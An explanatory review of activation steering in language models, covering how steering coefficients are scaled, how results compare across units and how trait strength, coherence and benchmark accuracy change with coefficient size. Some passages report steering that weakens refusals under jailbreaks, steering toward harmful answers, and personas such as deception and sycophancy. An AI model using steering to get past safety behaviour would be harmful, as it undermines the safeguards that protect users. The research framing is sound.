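# How large should an activation steering intervention be? Steering coefficients and the natural range of activations

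## What does a steering coefficient control, and what can it be measured against?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by altering its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes between input and output. The user's prompt and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. In the most common version, a researcher finds a direction in activation space associated with a concept or behaviour, such as anger, flattery or refusal, and adds a vector in that direction at one layer of the model. The output then tends to show more of that concept or behaviour, to a degree that depends on the size of the vector. A very small vector has no visible effect, and a very large one makes the output repetitive or nonsensical.

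The steering coefficient, usually written α, sets the size of the intervention. Published values range from 0.1 to more than 1,000, and much of that spread comes from differences in units.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of some thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

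hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and Fₗ is the layer's computation, including attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream. Layers only add to this sum, so anything added at one layer stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) bases its analysis on this property, which means that a steering vector added at a middle layer remains a separate term in the final vector, from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

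In nearly all current models, however, a layer starts by normalizing the residual stream vector h. One common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root-mean-square of all the entries, which equals ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is the length (or norm) of the vector and d is the number of entries. The result always has length √d, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 entries. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The input the layer works on therefore depends on the direction of h but not on its length.

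Adding a steering vector introduces a concept, but normalization means that it also weakens everything else in the activation. If the added vector has length s and is at right angles to h, normalization multiplies the original content by ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + s²), so the amount of weakening depends on the ratio of s to ‖h‖. An added vector half as long as h leaves the original content at 89% of its usual strength, one as long as h leaves it at 71%, and one ten times as long leaves it at 10%.

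At least for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the information about a concept lies in the activation's direction rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to detect these concepts from raw activation vectors, from the same vectors scaled to length 1, or from length alone. Across seven models, probes on the scaled vectors did about as well as probes on the raw ones, while probes on length alone stayed near chance. Adding a steering vector changes both direction and length, and Aparin and Gaintseva argue that researchers should specify the two separately instead of combining them in one coefficient.

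### Where the steering vector comes from

In symbols, additive steering replaces h with

h + αv

at a chosen layer, for some or all of the tokens. The vector v is the steering vector. The intervention size is the length of what actually goes in, |α| · ‖v‖.

A common way to compute v is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The second group may show the opposite of the concept or may be ordinary text. For example, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average over a sample of training text. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector v̂. The dot product v̂ · h, called the projection, measures how far an activation h extends along that direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli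 and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that such dot products match intuition fairly well token by token. With a steering vector for refusal, the words "I cannot help" had a positive component, and words describing the harmful act had a negative one.

The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of up to 34 million directions on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE approximates an activation x as

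x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the dictionary directions (the "decoder" vectors) and the fᵢ(x), which are never negative, give the amount of each. Training penalizes large totals of fᵢ, and as a result fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a feature, a researcher takes its dᵢ as v.

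The feature activation, the amount of a feature in a given activation, is fᵢ multiplied by the length of dᵢ. The values it takes on real text give it a natural scale. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets each feature's coefficient to its mean activation over the samples on which the model did well at the task. But the scale depends on the SAE. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, rescaled all activations before training so that their average squared length equalled the number of entries. A feature activation from such an SAE therefore has to be scaled back before the vector is added to the model.

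A researcher can also fix the amount of the concept instead of adding to it. This is clamping. To clamp a projection at the value c, one replaces h with

h + (c − v̂ · h) v̂

and for an SAE feature the same formula holds with the feature activation in place of the projection. Clamping is still the addition of a scaled vector, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) points out, but the scale now varies from token to token. If the concept is absent, clamping adds the whole of c; if the projection already equals c, it adds nothing. With a constant addition, by contrast, the final level depends on where the token started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of additive steering, since the same coefficient can leave two prompts at quite different levels of the behaviour. The usual settings for clamped SAE features are multiples of the highest activation that anyone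 has observed for the feature.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, a claim called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current form to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some features. The strong version covers all of them, but it has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that "linear"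 can refer to: that simple probes can detect a concept, that adding a vector changes the output accordingly, and that an activation is a sum of concept directions. The most important claim for choosing a coefficient is that the magnitude along a direction encodes the strength of the feature, which Braun (2025) lists under "scalability" in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. If that is true, raising α strengthens the feature, but the hypothesis does not specify a maximum α.

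### How the first papers chose a coefficient

Two papers from 2023 established the method, and both chose the coefficient largely by trying values and reading the output. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. They mostly used GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They searched a grid, usually of coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and noted that the coefficient is typically below 15. The coefficients in their showcase examples range from +1, for a vector that produced conspiracy theories, to +15,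 for "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt". At +100, a vector for weddings produced broken sentences.

Afterwards they measured how large these interventions were. For "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20, the effective coefficient was +10, which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. They roughly estimated that about 90% of the next layer's input came from the steering vector, and were surprised that the intervention worked. It may have worked partly because the two prompts were only a couple of tokens long, so the vector was added at only a couple of positions at the front and affected later tokens only through attention. The same pair of prompts at the same coefficient also made a proportionally smaller change deeper in the model.

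Turner and colleagues then tried the same examples on a larger Llama model with the same layers and coefficients. Several worked, but the anger vector and the vector for making the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome did not. A mismatch of scale is one possible reason, though the experiment does not rule out others.

Panickssery and colleagues, who developed Contrastive Activation Addition, replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour (such as flattering the user) and once in the letter that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the two versions' activations at the answer letter. They added it to Llama 2 Chat at every token after the user's prompt. They chose the best layer using multipliers of −1 and +1, then varied the multiplier at that layer.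 They first tried a wider range but kept to small values because larger multipliers degraded the open-ended text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. Their published example of flattery uses +2 and −2.

They also scaled the vectors for all behaviours to a common length, so that a multiplier of 1 would add a vector of the same length for each behaviour. They did not do this across layers, because the residual stream generally grows roughly exponentially through the model, and they wanted each layer's vector to keep the length it got from the activations. They conceded that this might have skewed their choice of layer, since the best multiplier could differ from one layer to the next.

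### Why the bare number cannot be compared

A coefficient of 10 in Activation Addition and a coefficient of 2 in Contrastive Activation Addition are not directly comparable. The vectors have different lengths and are added to different models. Activation Addition also adds its vector at only a handful of tokens, while Contrastive Activation Addition adds it at every generated token. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) observes that raw units remain the convention for reporting α. With a raw coefficient, the length of the injected vector depends unpredictably on both the steering vector and the model.

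Residual norms differ widely between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the mean residual norm at the steered layer was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Adding a unit-length direction with a coefficient of 10 would be a noticeable push in the Llama model and almost nothing in the Qwen model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma to steer SAE features. The paper attributes this gap mainly to the decoder vectors, which have length 1 in one SAE but not in the other. But its formula divides each decoder vector by its length before applying the coefficient, so the difference in vector length should have no effect. The difference in residual norms, about 22-fold between the Gemma and Llama models in *Steering grids*, looks like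 the better explanation for most of the gap.

Even within one model, the choice of unit matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model using the average difference between its activations on threatening and neutral scenes. At the layers in question, this difference has a length of 33 to 59, while the residual norm runs from about 244 to 391. Setting α = 1 therefore adds about seven times as much when the unit is the residual norm as when it is this difference. The paper rejects norm scaling, arguing that such a large push would move the activation far outside anything seen in training and produce degenerate text. This objection applies only to setting the coefficient to 1, since a coefficient of about 0.14 residual norms adds the same length as one such difference.

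Some researchers build the residual norm into the formula. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a unit-length direction by each token's own norm, so that α is a fraction of that norm. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) multiplies by the root-mean-square of the token's entries, which sounds similar and differs by a factor of √d. In a model with 4,096 entries per token, a coefficient of 12 in root-mean-square units adds 12/64 of the norm, or about 19%. The larger number is the smaller intervention: a coefficient of 1 in the units of *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* would add more than five times as much. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps a coefficient of the older kind and reports a ratio next to it. He rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length m within a layer, steers with α between −2 and 2, and then gives the relative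 strength

η = |α| · m / r

where r is the mean residual norm at that layer. Rescaling has a small cost of its own. A behaviour whose vector was originally half the average length receives, at α = 1, twice its own difference of means.

| Source | What the coefficient multiplies | Nonzero sizes used |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | difference between two prompts, at its raw length | 1 to 15 in the successful examples |
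| Panickssery and colleagues | difference of means, at one length for all behaviours | 1 and 2 |
| Raj | difference of means, at the average length for the layer | 0.5 to 2 |
| *Steering grids* | SAE direction of length 1 | up to 10 (Llama), 400 (Gemma), 1,000 (Qwen) |
| *Hidden Commitment* | direction of length 1 times the root-mean-square of the token's entries | 2 to 12 |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | direction of length 1 times the token's norm | 0.1 to 1 |

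### Four yardsticks

Comparing interventions requires dividing the added length, s = |α| · ‖v‖, by a quantity measured in the same model at the same layer. Four such quantities are commonly used, and an intervention that looks small relative to one can look extreme relative to another.

The difference between class means is the distance, along the steering direction, from the average text without the concept to the average text with it. A difference-of-means vector has exactly this length, so α = 1 adds one difference. For an SAE direction, researchers have to measure the distance on two sets of labelled text. The distance depends heavily on the comparison set. If "Hate" lies as far on one side of neutral text as "Love" lies on the other, the vector from "Hate" to "Love" is twice as long as the vector from neutral text to "Love", so a coefficient of 1 adds twice as much for the same concept.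 The distance also depends on where in the text it is measured. Panickssery and colleagues take their vectors from the answer letter of a multiple-choice question, and the distance may not be the same in the middle of a paragraph.

The standard deviation of the projections measures their spread, which a pair of averages does not, and estimating it requires only a sample of ordinary text, without labels. Dividing s by this standard deviation shows how large the shift is relative to the variation that later layers normally receive. Dividing the difference between class means by it shows how cleanly the direction separates the two kinds of text. Braun examined that separation for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering worked more reliably where the separation was better.

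Standard deviations are a sensible unit when the projections roughly follow a bell curve. SAE feature activations do not, because they are zero on most tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, always at a strength of 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.1, so an ordinary activation counts as 100 standard deviations.

Researchers who steer with SAE features therefore more often measure the coefficient against the feature's highest observed activation. They often have this number already, because they interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The model has also reached this level at least once without steering. But the maximum comes from a single token, which may be unusual, and it can only rise as the sample grows. If a feature's active values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, the expected maximum is about 37 in a sample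 of 1,000 active tokens and about 72 in a sample of a million. Two groups that steer the same feature at "the maximum" can use coefficients that differ by a factor of two only because they ran different amounts of text.

The residual norm is the easiest of the four to obtain, because it needs only a few passages of text, with no labels or steering direction. The ratio s/‖h‖ also determines how much normalization shrinks the rest of the activation. However, the norm describes the whole vector and not the steering direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length ‖h‖ has a typical projection of ‖h‖/64 on a random direction, so adding half the norm along that direction is a shift of 32 times the typical projection. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, and they usually vary more than this along a direction that carries a concept, but half the norm is still a larger shift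 than it sounds.

A few very large entries can also distort the mean norm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found such entries in the residual stream, always in the same few dimensions and mostly on the first token or on punctuation. In Llama 2 7B the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. A token whose 4,096 entries all had the median size would have a norm of about 13. If a passage contained 99 such tokens and one token with that largest entry, the mean norm would be about 39, three times the norm of each of the other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that the phenomenon persists in newer models. In Qwen3-4B, the first token jumps in size at one particular layer and keeps that size afterwards. Leaving out the first token, or using the median norm instead of the mean, removes most of the distortion.

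The measured norm depends on which tokens are included. *Steering grids* gives a norm of 1,577 for the Qwen model, which is a mean over all the prompt tokens, including the fixed tokens that open a chat. The mean over the tokens that the model generated was about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 is therefore 0.63 times the reported norm but about 1.2 times the norm on the generated tokens. Norms also vary from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva measured much larger variation in Gemma than in most layers of the Llama and Qwen models, and suspected that this was due to a difference in where Gemma applies normalization.

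### One intervention in four units

In this invented example, the residual norm at some layer is 60. Projections on the unit-length steering vector average 2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 4. They average 14 on text about the concept, and the highest projection in the whole sample is 40. Someone then adds the steering vector, scaled to length 30.

| Yardstick | Its value | The added length of 30 in this unit | Average projection of ordinary text after adding one unit |
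|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 14 − 2 = 12 | 2.5 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of projections | 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Highest observed activation | 40 | 0.75 | 42 |
| Residual norm | 60 | 0.5 | 62 |

Four papers could report this same intervention with coefficients of 2.5, 7.5, 0.75 and 0.5. If all four instead reported a coefficient of 1, the vectors they added could have lengths anywhere from 4 to 60.

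The intervention moves the average piece of ordinary text from 2 to 32. That is below the observed maximum of 40, so the model has produced a projection this high at least once. But it is also 18 above the average for text about the concept, a gap of four and a half standard deviations of ordinary text. The setting therefore looks safe when compared with the maximum and too large when compared with the class means. The maximum shows only that such a value can occur, perhaps on one token in a million, whereas steering imposes it on every token that receives the vector.

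Normalization slightly reduces the effect of steering. Steering increases the activation's norm from 60 to about 68, so normalization scales down everything the next layer receives by 12%, and the projection of 32 has the effect that 28 would have in an activation of the usual norm. Steering also raises the cosine between the activation and the steering direction from 0.03 to 0.47, about twice the 0.23 for text about the concept, if that text's activation also has a norm of 60.

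All of this assumes text that starts at the ordinary average. Adding the same 30 to a token that starts at 14, in a passage about the concept, brings it to 44, above anything in the sample. The sample's highest token goes from 40 to 70. Clamping the projection at 32 would instead raise the ordinary token by 30 and the concept token by 18, and lower the highest token by 8.

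## What happens to the output as the coefficient grows?

In most experiments, raising the coefficient first strengthens the target behaviour and then weakens it, while the text gets steadily worse. Researchers measure this by giving a model the same prompts at several coefficients and scoring the outputs for the target behaviour, general quality (such as coherence or accuracy on a benchmark), and sometimes related behaviours that should have stayed the same. For open-ended text, a second language model, called a judge, usually scores each output against written criteria, often from 0 to 100.

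### The target behaviour

Tests over a narrow range of coefficients show only the rise in the steered trait. *PERSONA* (2026) used coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 to steer toward ten personality traits, the high and low ends of each factor in the five-factor model. Trait scores rose steadily with the coefficient, and judges from three organisations agreed on this.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours by adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A coefficient of 1 already adds the whole difference between the class means,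 so most of this range consists of very large interventions.

The curve varied by behaviour. Persona archetypes (such as pirates and vegan advocates) and style or format cues peaked highest, at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner, and impersonations of public figures did worst. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting and style, departed from the inverted U and benefited from stronger steering, plausibly because text can satisfy a formatting rule without making sense. Within this group, steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than a plain instruction in the prompt.

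The ranking of the groups is less certain than the shape of the curve. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, personality traits had the highest average score under steering (90.8) of the four groups with published averages, followed by misaligned behaviours (71.3), persona archetypes (67.1) and public figures (51.4). These averages are hard to reconcile with personality traits having lower peaks than archetypes, unless the two analyses used different coefficients.

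The peak also depends on how many examples were used to make the steering vector. For the vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors made from many examples kept improving at higher coefficients, and the text collapsed at a higher coefficient too. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector. But they also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. The same coefficient therefore changed the activations by a smaller amount, which may explain part of the apparent gain in tolerance.

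In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors and coefficients from −5 to 5. Most of their scores came from automatic classifiers and word statistics, which they checked against language-model judges. In Llama 8B, the sentiment score kept rising up to a coefficient of 5. The score for staying on a chosen topic rose up to 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had degraded. They tested no coefficients between 2 and 5, so the topic score could have peaked anywhere in that range. Toxicity hardly changed until the coefficient reached about 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. By then the output was often a loop of toxic words.

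The prompt also shifts these curves. Steering alone needed a coefficient of about ±1.5 to move the average sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries halfway to the positive or negative end of the scale. When the prompt also asked for that sentiment, ±0.5 was enough.

A low score for the target behaviour can mean either that the model is behaving normally or that it can barely write. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful answers on 313 prompts and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent, with coherence above 50 out of 100. At a coefficient of 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one met both criteria. At 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at 5 only four were, so the number that met both criteria was close to zero at both ends of the range.

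### Coherence and benchmark accuracy

As the coefficient grows, steered text often becomes false before it becomes unreadable. Braun and colleagues found that models first invented facts that fitted the steering direction, mostly at coefficients above 2 in absolute value. For example, a summary steered toward positive sentiment would report happy events that the article did not contain. This was more common with sentiment than with readability, which concerns style more than content. At still higher coefficients, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. The coefficient at which damage began also depended on the property being steered. In Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written references was stable for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, but for toxicity it had dropped substantially by the first coefficient tested above 1.

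In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to undo bad instructions. They told Llama-3.3-70B in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it toward honesty or compassion with coefficients from 1 to 5. A coefficient of 1 added the difference between class means once. The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b judged the outputs. They looked for the setting with the highest trait score that kept at least 90% of the normally instructed model's coherence.

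The best coefficient for honesty was 4, at layer 26. It raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 and lowered coherence from 94 to 89. The best coefficient for compassion was 2, at layer 29. It raised the compassion score from 25 to 78 and lowered coherence only from 88 to 87. At coefficients of 4 and above, the compassionate answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024, so many of these answers probably reached it. The honesty answers kept their usual length.

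These best values hold only under the conditions tested. Herbster and colleagues added the vector to every token, including the prompt. When they added it only to generated tokens, the same coefficient of 4 raised honesty to just 38. Some damage also appeared only in longer conversations. With the compassion coefficient at 2, coherence declined over ten turns, and the model increasingly reused its own sentences.

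Benchmark accuracy results are less consistent. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, using nine "steering factors" from −20 to 20, a range the researchers called arbitrary. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, gave a similar result. The boundaries at ±5 are approximate because the researchers tested only nine factors.

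Neither the post nor its appendix defines the unit of the factor. The post refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for details of the method. There, Templeton and colleagues set features to multiples of their highest observed activation, so a factor of 5 would mean five times the maximum. However, they clamped the features, whereas the 2024 post describes adding a constant, so the factor may not mean the same thing in both.

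*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes sample outputs that show the loss of quality. Durmus et al. prompted the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the output contained several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a factor of 5, the output used "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, the output rambled about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

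Later work found that accuracy on MMLU can stay the same while the text becomes incoherent. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced a widely used recipe for steering vectors, which takes the difference between mean activations on responses under system prompts that induce a trait and on responses under prompts that suppress it. Chen and colleagues mainly subtracted these vectors to suppress unwanted traits. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) used the recipe to both amplify and suppress six personas, including "evil", "sycophancy" and "humorous", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Coherence fell in both cases, but earlier and more steeply when a persona was amplified. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except "hallucination", even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of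 following instructions, fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found large losses on the same benchmark. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", it finds SAE features that distinguish examples of the behaviour from counterexamples and chooses a strength for each. They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. They used only the tool's default strength, so the results give one point on the curve for each model.

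| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Steering the 8B model to be concise left accuracy at 61%, while steering it to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32% and coherence to 1.4. The behaviours that changed most were generally those that exam answers do not normally show, such as humour and emotion, and steering towards them also did the most damage.

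The way the questions were asked probably explains much of the disagreement about MMLU. Sprejer and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, so steering could disrupt every step. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format, which often happened when the output was incoherent. A model that only has to name one of four options produces very little text under steering, so its score can stay the same at a coefficient that would make a paragraph incoherent. A stable multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a coefficient won't damage longer writing.

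### Behaviours that should have stayed the same

Steering can have side effects on related behaviours even at coefficients that leave general quality intact. In Anthropic's experiments, MMLU accuracy held up across coefficients from −5 to 5. Yet moving the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. Over the same range, steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9.

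Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to be more harmful, less biased or less prone to hallucination, and looked for side effects across 17 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, changed far more, as did moral and political judgments, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

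Some side effects of steering appear only when someone attacks the model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. They call steering specific if it changes only what it is supposed to change, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, which here is refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it keeps that behaviour under difficult conditions, here when the harmful request comes with a jailbreak, a text designed to get past the model's safeguards.

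The coefficient for each model and method was the one that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. In Llama 8B, steering with a difference-of-means vector raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92%. The safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but it fell from 0.55 to 0.27 when jailbreaks were used. All five steering methods lowered the safety score with jailbreaks in all four models, usually by a statistically significant amount.

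They found the same pattern when steering models to rely on a supplied document over what they learned in training. In Llama 8B, accuracy on questions with an updated document rose from 35% to 52%, and accuracy without any document fell by only one point. But with an irrelevant document on a similar topic, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%.

A smaller coefficient might reduce these losses, but the coefficient's size is unlikely to be their only cause. One of the five methods has no coefficient, because it removes a direction from the activations instead of adding a multiple of it. It still reduced Llama 8B's safety score under jailbreaks by 0.25. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests also affects the harmful ones.

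### Model size

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a blog post, describes a small test of how wide the range is between steering too weakly and too strongly. The author had Claude try to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into giving the wrong type of bird for a caracara, which is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. At each strength, the test measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python tasks. The usable window is the set of strengths at which the answer has changed but the model can still do the coding tasks.

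The window narrowed as the models got larger, and it disappeared in the largest ones, which became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. Two more questions, on geography and planets, gave the same trend in the three smaller models. Residual norms differ between models, which could make a window look wider or narrower in raw units, but this difference cannot explain why the window disappeared.

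Braun and colleagues found the opposite for summaries, where steering controlled larger models more effectively and damaged their text less. In the Auto Steer experiments, steering also lowered the 70B model's accuracy less than the 8B model's, by 12 points rather than 18. The kind of target may explain the difference. Steering sentiment or tone doesn't conflict with facts the model has learned, whereas steering it to call a falcon an owl does. The blog post speculates that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make one added vector easier to override. Its test is also very small, with three questions and vectors made from single pairs of words. The result suggests that larger models can be both harder to damage and harder to steer toward the target, and that the range of usable coefficients depends on which effect grows faster with size.

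### Where the curves agree

Every study that tested a wide enough range found that large coefficients damage the text. The coefficient at which damage starts usually depends on the behaviour, even within one model, although all 29 features in Anthropic's study had roughly the same safe range. Three of the studies can be loosely compared because they used roughly the same unit, the difference between class means.

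| Source | Where the vector goes | Text mostly intact at | Clear damage at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | middle to late layers | up to about 1.5 (sentiment), 1 (toxicity) | above 2 (sentiment), above 1 (toxicity) |
| Herbster and colleagues | one layer | 4 (honesty), 2 (compassion) | 4 (compassion) |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | layers 0 to 15 | 1 | 3 |

In this unit, damage starts at coefficients in the low single digits. The steep collapse in the last row is consistent with the larger total intervention, since that experiment used vectors for 16 layers instead of one. These measurements alone do not establish what causes the rise and collapse.

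### How the metric moves the best coefficient

The best coefficient also depends on how researchers combine the scores. In this invented example, a trait and coherence both have scores from 0 to 100:

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 20 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 50 |
| Coherence | 95 | 94 | 88 | 75 | 45 | 10 |

Given the same curves, someone who looks only at the trait would choose a coefficient of 4. Requiring coherence above 50, the threshold in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, gives 3. Requiring 90% of the original coherence, as Herbster and colleagues did, gives 2.

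The shape of the target curve depends partly on the scorer. A sentiment classifier can give a high score to a string of cheerful words, so its curve may keep rising after the text has stopped making sense. A judge that looks for a trait in a meaningful answer is more likely to produce an inverted U. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question and found that the match with the intended type kept rising with the coefficient while fluency and format got worse. It connects the points on its curves only where the fluency score is above 4, so that readers do not mistake the other points for success.

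Studies also define "coherence" differently. Izawa and colleagues counted made-up content against it, while Herbster and colleagues asked mainly about fluency, structure and grammar. A fluent summary with an invented event would lose points under the first definition and perhaps none under the second. Invented facts tend to appear at lower coefficients than repetition does, so the limit should be lower under the first definition.

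Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, can be a misleading measure of output quality. Repetitive text may score well because a model can find it easy to predict. Izawa and colleagues found no clear relation between perplexity and coherence. Goyal and Daumé avoided a similar problem by measuring fluency only on ordinary requests, because a model that answers everything with a stock refusal would look very fluent.

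One way to compare steering methods fairly is to hold coherence constant. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the coefficient at which each method reaches a chosen level of coherence. It repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 10, keeping the upper half if the text at the midpoint is more coherent than required and the lower half if it is not, until the range is narrower than 0.01 or it runs out of steps. It then estimates the trait score at the chosen coherence from the two nearest results. This avoids the problem of units because it doesn't compare the coefficients themselves. But the search assumes that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient grows, and someone still has to decide how much coherence to give up.

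## Why does the effect rise, peak and then collapse?

A language model can collapse into repetition at large coefficients even if no part of it malfunctions. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau solve a simplified language model exactly and find that steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on the coefficient. At first, tokens linked to the concept become more probable. As the coefficient grows, the few tokens with the strongest link dominate.

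### The simplified model

The vocabulary of this model consists of non-overlapping groups of tokens, called concepts. Lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters could be three concepts. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, although the next token may come from another. A token z follows a context with probability a_z if the two share a concept, and with a smaller probability, b_z, if they don't. An "e", for instance, is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

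The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The model has no attention, normalization or further layers between the steered vector and the output.

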